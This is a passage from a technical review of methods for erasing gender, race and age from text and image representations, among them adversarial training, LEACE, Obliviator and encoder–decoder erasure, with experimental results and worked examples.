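No setting was best for all three attributes, and none reduced leakage to chance. The best results understate the leakage because each is the lowest of several. With 10,000 tweets, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point, so some of the differences between settings may be noise. On the skewed data, larger adversaries raised leakage from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%, while using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

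Stronger adversarial training was also unstable. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never got above 50% accuracy, and with ten adversaries the encoder could not learn its task. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), which applied the approach to word vectors, also describes the method as hard to get right because poor settings make training diverge quickly.

### Where the leak came from

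The leakage could have been due to overfitting, if the encoder and adversary had completely removed the attribute from the training tweets but had no effect on new ones. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Overfitting would have produced accuracies near 50%, but they ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task, so the adversary had missed information in its own training data.

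They also encoded 166,000 tweets from the race corpus that had not been used in the adversarial training. The attacker recovered race from the sentiment encoder's representations of these tweets with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the original development set.

Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times with different random starts to find tweets that consistently revealed their writers' dialect, meaning that at least nine of the ten attackers classified them correctly. Examples included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" for African-American English, and "I want to be tan again" for Standard American English. These tweets contain real clues, though not the most obvious markers of either dialect. Their words were also significantly rarer than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training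 for the adversary to remove the dialect information they carry. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because rare words may simply be more distinctive of a dialect.

Another experiment compared the encoder's two parts, the input word vectors and the recurrent layer that combines them. The researchers swapped these parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained against five. The attacker reached 67.8% with the recurrent layer from the first encoder and the word vectors from the second, and 59.3% with the opposite combination. Most of the leak therefore came from the recurrent layer, which suggests that removing dialect words from the vocabulary would not have been enough. The first combination leaked more than the original encoder trained without an adversary (64.5%), so the contributions of the two parts do not simply add up.

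### New authors and new kinds of text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked what the attackers had learned. They distinguish three kinds of correlation. Some hold almost everywhere, such as the link between gender and the phrase "as a mother". Others hold only within one sample or domain. For example, "bling" may go with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews. The rest arise by chance in a finite dataset. An attacker can exploit all three when its training and test tweets are drawn at random from the same collection, but the chance correlations would not affect decisions about new people.

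Barrett and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments on the mention task and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors absent from the training data. They then applied the attackers, without retraining, to two other Twitter samples and to blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The table shows the attackers' accuracy for encoders trained without and with an adversary.

| Test data | Age, without | Age, with | Gender, without | Gender, with |
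|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, almost every result is close to 50%. The columns without an adversary matter most. If an attacker cannot predict gender or age in new samples even from the undebiased encoder, there was no general leak for adversarial training to remove, and the original experiment could not show whether it would have removed one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on peculiarities of PAN16.

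A small test with human readers also suggested that the tweets contained few obvious signs of gender. The researchers picked the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the author's gender correctly and most confidently, and asked 28 people to rate each author on a scale from certainly male (1) to certainly female (9). For the undebiased encoder, tweets by men averaged 4.68 and tweets by women 5.69, and the difference was not statistically significant.

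Some of the results do not fit this conclusion well. On new authors within PAN16, the attackers still beat chance significantly, so they had learned more than the habits of individual users. The blog result for age after debiasing, 55.1%, is also significant. Barrett and colleagues do not mark the 52.6% on the 100 new authors as significant. It comes from 49,600 tweets, which would put it far above chance if the tweets were independent, but each author wrote hundreds of them. The study had no new Twitter sample for age.

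The transfer test also shows only that a rule learned on PAN16 fails elsewhere, not that the information is absent. An attacker with labelled blogs could train a classifier on their representations and might find a different rule that works. The test is informative about fairness, because a deployed classifier also applies rules from its training data to new people. It is much less informative about privacy, because whoever receives the vectors can train a new classifier on them.

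The race results still stand. Barrett and colleagues did not test race, which had produced the largest leaks, or the sentiment task. The 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets is the kind of evidence they found lacking for gender and age, although those tweets came from the same corpus and were labeled by the same automatic procedure. Barrett and colleagues say that their results do not show whether adversarial training works, and do not affect the main 2018 finding that it does not always remove an attribute.

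### Adversaries that look for different clues

Later work on the race tweets supports that finding. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) say in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* that several adversaries with different random starts tend to learn much the same thing. They added a penalty that grows when two adversaries' hidden layers overlap, which pushes each adversary towards different clues.

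Han and colleagues used DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis on more than a billion tweets, as their text encoder. Elazar and Goldberg had already recovered race from its representations with 84.7% accuracy. Han and colleagues left DeepMoji unchanged and trained two more layers on top of it, using skewed data in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. They used a linear attacker, first on the last hidden layer and then on the model's output. They also measured how far the model's true positive rate (the share of tweets with one sentiment that it classifies correctly) and true negative rate (the same share for the other sentiment) differed between the two groups.

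| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| INLP (repeated projection) | 68.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 74.1% | 85.3% | 63.2% | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5% | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 | 24.7 |

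The diverse adversaries cut the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 to 8.4 percentage points and made the classifier more accurate on the balanced test set. Yet race was almost as easy to recover from the hidden layer as before. The final classifier had largely stopped using information that was still present. Han and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy. They attribute this partly to the frozen DeepMoji network, although the two trainable layers above it could have discarded the information.

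The design of the adversaries matters as well as their number. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) studies programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tries to remove clues that let them guess the answer from the second sentence alone. After training against five adversaries, a new classifier could relearn less of this bias than after training against one. Adversaries protected better against attackers of their own type, linear or nonlinear, so a developer who does not know which type to expect has no single best choice.

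### Adversarial scrubbing

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) changed the loss used to train the encoder against the adversary. Under gradient reversal, the encoder's loss is lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong, which the encoder can achieve by swapping the two groups' positions. Their main loss instead rewards the encoder when the adversary's probabilities are close to 50:50. They also tried a loss that penalises any probability on the correct group. With two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite one, and a new classifier could still retrieve the attribute. They kept this loss only for a dataset with three gender labels.

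Their system passes the output of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, through a small additional network called the scrubber. They tested it on tweets from the same two collections. When trained without an adversary, BERT leaked more than the older LSTM, with attackers recovering race at 31.2 percentage points above chance, compared with 14.5 for the LSTM. Scrubbing lowered BERT's excess from 31.2 to 8.2 points for race, from 18.5 to 0.8 for gender and from 10.1 to 4.7 for age. Sentiment accuracy on the race data fell from 76.4% to 72.9%, while accuracy on the mention task barely changed. Race was still easier to recover from the scrubbed BERT output than from Elazar and Goldberg's LSTM with five adversaries, where the excess was 4.8 points.

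The apparent success in removing gender did not hold in a second experiment by the same researchers, which used 120,000 PAN16 training tweets labeled for both gender and age. When they scrubbed gender alone, an attacker could still predict it with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 64.2, compared with 48.6 in the first experiment and 50 for chance. Scrubbing both attributes at once lowered the gender score to 54.4. BERT's own output, before the scrubber, kept much more information than the scrubbed vector, with an F1 score of 69.7 for race compared with 58.2.

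Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their system does not leak the attribute, assuming that training converges and that the adversary can predict the attribute as well as possible. The second assumption failed in 2018, so the proof cannot replace a test with a new attacker. Researchers were still testing scrubbing against nonlinear attackers in 2026.

### Gradient reversal in 2026

Recent experiments have used larger models and text other than tweets. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model that they trained to summarise hospital stays. The attribute was the patient's recorded race, in five groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They examined two vectors that a hospital's software might store: the model's internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word)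 of the input, and the average of its states over all tokens.

After 1,200 training steps, gradient reversal on the last-token vector brought a linear attacker down to 20.3% and a nonlinear one to 20.6%, both statistically indistinguishable from chance. There was little leakage to remove, since ordinary training without adversarial pressure had left the attackers at 23.0% and 21.9%. After 2,000 steps of adversarial training, they were back up to 22.7% and 22.8%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend saving the model at intervals and choosing a version by testing it on separate data. Raising λ to 0.5 didn't lower the leakage after 2,000 steps, and it halved the summaries' overlap with those written by clinicians.

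The averaged vector leaked much more than the last-token vector of the same model, which was at chance. Attackers recovered race from averaged vectors with 27% to 33% accuracy. Training a nonlinear adversary directly on the averaged vector still left attackers with 30.8% accuracy in the best case. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging collects weak clues from many words, which would make them harder to suppress. Attackers also recovered race from the generated summaries with 29.9% accuracy, about the same as from the summaries in the hospital records.

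*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a result closer to full removal. In a model for tabular data, gradient reversal with λ = 25 reduced a nonlinear attacker's AUROC for the sensitive attribute to 0.542. Both 2026 experiments used attackers trained after the encoder, as Elazar and Goldberg had urged. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) still uses the older reasoning, describing the representations that gradient reversal produces in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, as demographically invariant because the encoder learns to maximise the adversary's error. That inference holds only if the adversary reaches the minimum loss.

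## Gender in biographies after linear and nonlinear erasure

Researchers can rarely confirm that an adversary has reached its minimum loss. The alternative is an edit that provably prevents every attacker of a stated kind from recovering the removed attribute. Researchers have tested many such edits on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019.

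Each biography is labeled with one of 28 occupations and a gender, recorded as male or female. The task is to predict the occupation y from a representation h of the text while hiding the gender Z, so the collection is a public stand-in for the CV screener. Men make up 53.7% of the people, which sets the chance level for an attacker, and professors make up 30%. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, started from representations from which gender could be predicted with 99.4% accuracy. Accuracy near 100% is expected because a third-person biography usually contains "he" or "she".

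Hiding gender completely limits how accurately a classifier can predict occupation from the biographies, because some occupations employ mostly women and others mostly men. Suppose there were only two occupations and equal numbers of women and men, with 80% of the women working as nurses and 80% of the men as surgeons. A classifier that uses a gender-free representation must predict "nurse" for the same share of women as of men. The true shares differ by 60 percentage points, so its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60%, and its overall accuracy cannot exceed 70%, compared with 80% for guessing from gender alone.

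### What equal averages guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gave linear erasure an exact theory. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, defends against affine predictors, which are linear predictors with a constant added. The theorem behind it concerns convex losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. No affine predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when the groups have equal means:

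μ(women) = μ(men)

This is the same as requiring every coordinate of h to have zero covariance with Z.

In one half of the proof, the two groups have the same mean, so an affine predictor gives both the same average prediction. Replacing each prediction with that average cannot raise a convex loss, so some constant does at least as well as the predictor. In the other half, the means differ. If we start from the best constant and add a small multiple of each person's position along the line joining the means, cross-entropy initially falls at a rate proportional to the squared distance between the means, so the constant was not optimal.

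Many edits would make the means equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest expected squared change to the vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on medical embeddings, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

The factors act from right to left:

- h − μ is the vector's deviation from the mean μ of all the biographies.
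- Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) is called whitening, and it stretches and rotates the space until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If some directions have no variance at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.
- P projects onto the directions in which the whitened coordinates covary with Z.
- Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

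With two groups, P covers at most one direction. Writing δ for μ(women) − μ(men), the formula simplifies to:

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Like mean projection, LEACE moves every vector parallel to δ, the difference between the women's and men's means. Mean projection sets the distance using the plain inner product with δ, while LEACE also accounts for the coordinates' variances and correlations, which keeps the total change as small as possible. For the average woman's representation, LEACE subtracts δ times the share of men in the data, which gives exactly μ, the overall mean. The average man's representation also moves to μ.

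A company could fit this formula on CVs whose authors' gender it knows and then apply it to new CVs without asking applicants their gender. If it knew every applicant's gender, a smaller edit would be enough. *LEACE* also derives this edit, which for two groups subtracts the mean of the person's own group and adds the overall mean.

### Four points that defeat a linear probe

A nonlinear function can perfectly separate two groups that have the same mean. For example, in a representation with two coordinates and four equally common values, group A could occupy the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B could occupy (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. A logistic probe, which turns an affine score into a probability, learns to assign 50% to everyone, at a loss of 1 bit. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for everyone in group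 A and −1 for everyone in group B.

The guarantee doesn't even cover every linear rule, because the theorem rules out a loss below 1 bit but doesn't limit accuracy. Suppose a person picks the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 by hand and assigns points above it to group A and all others to group B. This rule classifies three of the four points correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Training a logistic probe would not produce that line, because the loss on the fourth point is too high. With the score x₁ + x₂ − 1, the loss is about 0.45 bits on each of the three correct points and 4.4 bits on (−1, −1), an average of 1.44 bits.

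*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the same gap affects the AUROC, because it depends on rankings. Suppose a quarter of the women have a score of 3, the other women have −1, and all men have 0. The averages are equal, but a randomly chosen woman scores below a randomly chosen man 75% of the time. Averages can also be equal across all biographies but differ within a single occupation, which is a form of conditional leakage.

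### Predictions that pass gender on

Even when no linear classifier can find gender in h, a linear occupation classifier trained on h can make predictions that reveal gender if it chooses among more than two occupations. Earlier work on linear erasure had assumed otherwise. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved this result in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, and also proved that with only two occupations, the predictions reveal nothing about gender under certain conditions.

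They consider log-linear models, which include the logistic probe and its extension to several classes, the softmax classifier. For a class V of predictors, they measure the information that the class can extract:

I_V(h → Z) = H(Z) − (lowest expected cross-entropy of any predictor in V)

A representation is guarded to within ε if this quantity is below ε. When V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives the ordinary mutual information, which obeys the data-processing inequality. The inequality can fail for a restricted class because an intermediate step may put the information into a form that predictors in the class can use.

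The theorem for two occupations uses simplified logistic models that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. If one such model predicts the occupation and a second predicts gender from that prediction, a single model of the same kind could make the same gender prediction directly from h. The guard on h already limits that single model, so the occupation prediction also leaks less than ε. The proof requires both the attribute and the task to be two-valued.

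These simplified models can make a large leak look small. If the only allowed outputs are 51% and 49%, a model that identifies everyone's gender correctly still has a loss of 0.97 bits, so gender counts as guarded to within 0.03 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add a definition based on accuracy. If women and men are equally numerous and no logistic model predicts gender with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the share of women and the share of men assigned to an occupation differ by at most 2ε. This matches the limit implied by Edwards and Storkey's result, and it holds even if one occupation is mostly female and the other mostly male.

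With four classes, the guard fails in the four-point example. A softmax classifier can give each quadrant its own label by using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by the same positive number. Its score for each class is linear in h, and so is the boundary between any two classes, but choosing the class with the highest score is nonlinear. A second linear model then only needs to assign two of the labels to group A and the other two to group B.

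To test the theory on Bias in Bios, the researchers edited BERT representations with RLACE, a linear method that trains a projection adversarially against a log-linear predictor of gender. Afterwards, log-linear models predicted gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. For 15 random pairs of occupations, the predictions of ordinary occupation classifiers leaked little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers whose labels served only to help a second model predict gender. With two labels, the classifiers leaked some gender information because RLACE's protection did not generalize perfectly to new biographies. With four to eight labels, the second model could recover almost all the gender information.

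Those last classifiers do not predict occupations, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict the 28 occupations would leak as much. It does show that an attacker needs only a softmax layer with eight labels followed by a linear model, which is in effect a neural network with eight hidden units.

### When the probe picks the wrong features

RLACE and INLP both use a classifier's weights to decide what to remove, on the assumption that a classifier trained to predict gender relies on the features that encode gender. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier is likely to use other features that correlate with the attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for 100% accuracy. Removing the features a classifier uses can therefore leave part of the attribute in place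 and, in the worst case, destroy the features needed for the task.

A small invented dataset has both problems. Its first coordinate encodes gender, its second encodes the task label, and the four combinations of gender and label are equally common.

| People | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Women, first half | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Women, second half | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Men, first half | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
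| Men, second half | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first coordinate gives everyone's gender, and the second coordinate is unrelated to gender, so deleting the first would erase gender completely without reducing task accuracy. But a linear support vector machine finds the direction with the widest gap between women and men. The gap is 2 along the first coordinate and about 2.83 along the diagonal (1, 1), so the machine gives both coordinates equal weight. Projecting out the diagonal produces the right-hand column, from which an attacker can still recover gender with 75% accuracy, while the best task accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A second round of projection would move everyone to (0, 0), removing all information about both labels.

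In this example the group means, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection would have removed the right one. In the biographies, the means also differ in features that encode occupation, and every method has to handle those features in some way. Kumar and colleagues extend their argument to adversarial training, where an encoder can defeat an adversary that relies partly on task features by damaging those features. They confirm both failures in experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets.

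### Measuring every kind of dependence

LEACE removes covariance between h and Z. To defeat nonlinear attackers, a method needs a measure that also detects relationships like the product in the four-point example. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether any smooth function f(h) of the representation covaries with any smooth function g(Z) of the attribute. HSIC sums the squares of the separate modes of covariation. If the sets of functions are rich enough, it is zero only when h and Z are independent.

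No search over functions is necessary to estimate it. A kernel k(h, h′) measures the similarity of two representations, for example with a Gaussian curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. For n people, the estimate is:

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(K C L C)

K holds the similarity of every pair of representations, L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and C subtracts averages. The result is large when people with similar representations tend to have the same gender.

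In the four-point example, let the similarity be exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points. A point has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.14 to the other point in its group, and 0.37 to each point in the other group. Two random draws from the same group have an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for draws from different groups. If L is 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 for others, HSIC is about 0.05. If the kernel is the plain inner product instead, both averages are 0, so HSIC is also 0, the condition LEACE enforces.

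Earlier kernel methods were meant to protect against nonlinear attackers by mapping h into a larger feature space and applying linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues argue that this protects only against attackers that are linear in the chosen space. In the four-point example, adding the product as a third coordinate, (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), makes the groups linearly separable, so linear erasure would remove that coordinate. But x₁ and x₂ remain, and an attacker can multiply them to recover the product. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, is designed to produce a representation in which no function chosen afterwards can detect the attribute.

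### Obliviator's two steps

Obliviator works on finished representations and repeats two steps:

1. Train a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. The same loss rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original representation, the input to the current round and, if they are available, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the encoder's output that covary as strongly as possible with the things to be preserved but have zero covariance with the attribute. The best of them, which an eigenvalue calculation identifies, become the input to the next round.

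The repetition matters because HSIC adds up all modes of covariation, and training tends to lose the weaker ones. The second step makes useful information more prominent before the next encoder is trained. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these rounds, its leakage fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

The single encoder also showed that one type of attacker can miss gender information that another finds. On the output of a version with four hidden layers, neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached about 80%. The networks failed because they were hard to train on the original output. After the second step reduced the number of dimensions, the same kind of network did about as well as the support vector machine. In the word-vector experiments with INLP, the pattern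 was reversed.

For their main comparison, Akbari and colleagues therefore attacked every representation ten times, with three training runs of a neural network and seven settings of the support vector machine, and kept the highest accuracy. They compared Obliviator with INLP, adversarial scrubbing, a kernel method called kSAL, and two methods based on rate-distortion, which measures how many bits it takes to encode a set of vectors at a given precision. The first of these two, FaRM, spreads out the vectors of people who share an attribute value, and the second, KRaM, is its kernel version. The table shows how far above chance the attackers' accuracy remained after the best of these older methods.

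| Data and attribute | BERT fine-tuned for the task | BERT left unchanged, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 14 points | 8 points |
| Tweets with sentiment labels, race | 13 points | 9 points |
| Tweets with mention labels, race | 12 points | 12 points |

Fine-tuning BERT made erasure harder for the older methods on the biographies and the sentiment tweets. On GPT-2 representations, two of these methods, FaRM and KRaM, also reduced the accuracy of occupation predictions to near chance. Obliviator brought the attackers' accuracy close to chance on all three datasets.

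When Obliviator erased gender from fine-tuned BERT representations without using occupation labels, it took 38 seconds to reduce attackers' accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%, but more than an hour to reduce it from 63% to chance. When accuracy on gender was 60%, occupation could still be predicted from the representations with about 85% accuracy.

How much erasure harms a task depends heavily on how strongly the task correlates with the erased attribute. Akbari and colleagues showed this for race in tweets by varying the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and giving sad tweets the complementary share. They used DeepMoji representations and stopped when the attackers reached 55%.

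| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. Even a perfect estimate would not have prevented all of the loss, because sentiment and race are correlated in the skewed samples, as occupation and gender are in the biographies.

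They also found that representations from newer language models lost less accuracy than those from BERT. They take this to suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can explain the difference between models, but the nurse-and-surgeon calculation sets a limit that no model can exceed. Obliviator has no guarantee either, because its proof of independence requires the true HSIC to be zero, and training can only lower an estimate from a finite sample.

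### Giving the decoder the gender

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler nonlinear method. An encoder e turns h into a new vector r = e(h), and a decoder d tries to reconstruct h from r and the person's gender. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖h − d(r, Z)‖² + λ HSIC(r, Z)

The first is averaged over the training data. The decoder receives the gender separately, so including it in r does not help, but the encoder must include everything else that the decoder needs. Training uses no occupation labels.

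The theory treats h as the product of two sources, Z and a hidden variable U that stands for everything else about the biography. If r is independent of Z, the information it keeps is:

I(h;r) = H(h|Z) − H(h|r,Z)

The last term is the uncertainty about h that remains for someone who knows both r and the gender. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so r keeps as much information about h as any gender-independent encoding can. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

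The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the trained encoder achieves independence. It also assumes that the variables are discrete, that each combination of U and Z produces a different h, and that U and Z are independent. The biographies violate the last assumption because occupation is part of U and depends on gender. When reconstruction is imperfect, a further result limits how much of U is lost, provided that small errors in h correspond to small errors in U, but it does not limit how much gender information remains.

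Simai and colleagues studied the violation in a simulation with four groups, where one of three hidden coordinates became increasingly tied to the attribute. Attackers' accuracy stayed near the 25% chance level throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third gradually became harder to recover. A good eraser should fail this way, though real representations do not divide so cleanly into coordinates.

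On the biographies, the new method preserved much more information about occupation than Obliviator did at similar levels of leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without occupation labels.

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Occupation accuracy before erasure | After Obliviator | After the encoder–decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
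| GPT-2 | 58% | – | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

Simai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods decide what to preserve. Rescaling r changes its HSIC with h but not their mutual information, so a higher HSIC does not necessarily mean that more information survives. For each configuration, they report the run with the best trade-off out of five, whereas Akbari and colleagues had reported the lowest curve among their runs. The Llama result is also far from full erasure, at 9 points above chance.

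Other kinds of attacker did little better on the BERT representations. A Gaussian-kernel machine reached 54.3% on gender, and a nearest-neighbour method reached 56.8%.

Simai and colleagues also decoded every BERT biography as though its subject belonged to the same gender, and a new classifier predicted occupation from the decoded vectors with about 80% accuracy. These vectors depend only on r, so they cannot contain more information about occupation than r does, yet classifiers trained on r itself reached only about 74%. If both figures come from the same encoder, the classifiers trained on r missed some of its information about occupation, and attackers may have missed information about gender in the same way. If the decoded vectors come from an encoder with a weaker penalty on HSIC, they provide little evidence about what survives full erasure.

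Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a trained attacker. On the two tweet datasets, they computed the HSIC between r and race in samples of held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see what values chance alone would produce. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size, at a threshold that would give a false positive in about one sample in 20. With the original BERT representations, the test detected race in every sample. After erasure, it detected race in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets it did so in 13 of 20 samples from the mention data and 10 of 20 from the sentiment data.

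## Attributes in photographs that no one asked the network to learn

Every erasure method described so far, including INLP, gradient reversal, LEACE and Obliviator, needs training examples labelled with the attribute to be removed, such as gender, race or age. But a photograph of a face shows far more than anyone has labelled, and a network can pass on attributes that its developers never thought to list.

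### Race and identity from a gender classifier

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) say that a network overlearns when it is trained on a simple task but also learns to recognise attributes the task does not need. They trained one network to predict gender from about 23,000 face photographs, scaled to 50 by 50 pixels. It had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two fully connected layers. The last of these, which should be the layer most specialised for the task, produced 64 numbers. An attack model trained on those numbers still predicted the person's race with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the largest group.

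An attacker using a second gender classifier, trained on 74,000 photographs of 500 people, identified the person in a photograph 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. With a third network, whose only task was to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, the attacker identified which of 365 types of scene a picture showed 31.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. This result is weaker evidence of overlearning because most of that network's convolutional layers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of objects.

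Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as uncorrelated with the tasks. They measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete dependence, and report 0.035 for gender and race and 0.044 for gender and identity. The figure for identity can't be right, because a person's identity determines their gender label, so V should be 1. Dividing by the larger number of categories in the formula, instead of the smaller, would give about the reported value. If the figure for race contains the same error, the correct value is still below 0.1, so race remains a fair example of an unrelated attribute. The overlap between gender and identity explains little of the identity leak, because knowing a person's gender can at most double the chance of guessing who they are, to 2.8%.

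The attacker's success does not prove that training taught the network about race, because even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about colour and shading. Song and Shmatikov found better evidence by reusing the gender classifiers' convolutional layers in new networks and training those on a labelled set 2% to 10% of the size of the original. The new networks beat ones trained from scratch by 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points at predicting race and by 7 to 15 points at identifying people, so learning to classify gender had produced features that were useful for recognising individuals.

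### Two kinds of censoring

Song and Shmatikov then tried to censor the attributes, their word for erasure during training. Adversarial censoring is the approach from the experiments on tweets. Information-theoretic censoring, which follows Moyer and colleagues, has the encoder maximise a single objective:

I(h;y) − β I(h;x) − λ I(h;Z)

The first term rewards information about the task label y. The second penalises any information about the photograph x, and the third penalises information about the attribute Z. The table shows accuracies for all four photograph collections. In the last collection, the network learned to recognise people from cropped pictures of their heads, and the attacker judged whether two heads came from the same photograph.

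| Prediction | Chance | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: gender | 52.3% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Attribute: race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Task: gender | 53.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Attribute: identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Task: indoor or outdoor | 56.2% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Attribute: type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
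| Task: person | 7.7% | 77.3% | 52.0% | 29.6% |
| Attribute: same photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

Adversarial censoring and information-theoretic censoring both removed a little under half of the race leak and only slightly reduced task performance. Performance fell much more when the task was recognising people. Adversarial censoring lowered it by 25 points, and information-theoretic censoring lowered it by 48 points while removing less of the attribute.

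The scene results don't fit Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes. Knowing only whether a scene is indoors or outdoors doubles the chance of guessing the scene correctly, to about 2.7%. After information-theoretic censoring, which lowered the network's accuracy on its own task by 1.6 points, the attacker guessed correctly 2.3% of the time. By this test, the censored representation revealed no more about the scene than the indoor/outdoor label does.

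Giving the adversary more weight did not generally help. On the 500-person collection, gender accuracy fell, while identification fell slightly or not at all. On the smaller face collection, race became easier to recover. The researchers suspect that the adversary overpowered the rest of the training.

Raising β did reduce leakage, but it could also stop the network from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight aimed at the attribute itself, stopped the two gender classifiers from learning and left the leak where it was. The reason lies in how the method approximates the last term. Because the encoder computes h from x alone,

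I(h;Z) = I(h;x) − I(h;x|Z)

so one way to lower I(h;Z) is to keep as much information about the photograph as possible beyond what the attribute already tells. In practice, a decoder tries to rebuild the photograph from h and Z, and the encoder earns a reward for a good reconstruction. With a large λ this reward dominated, and h went on storing details of the photograph, including details that revealed the attribute.

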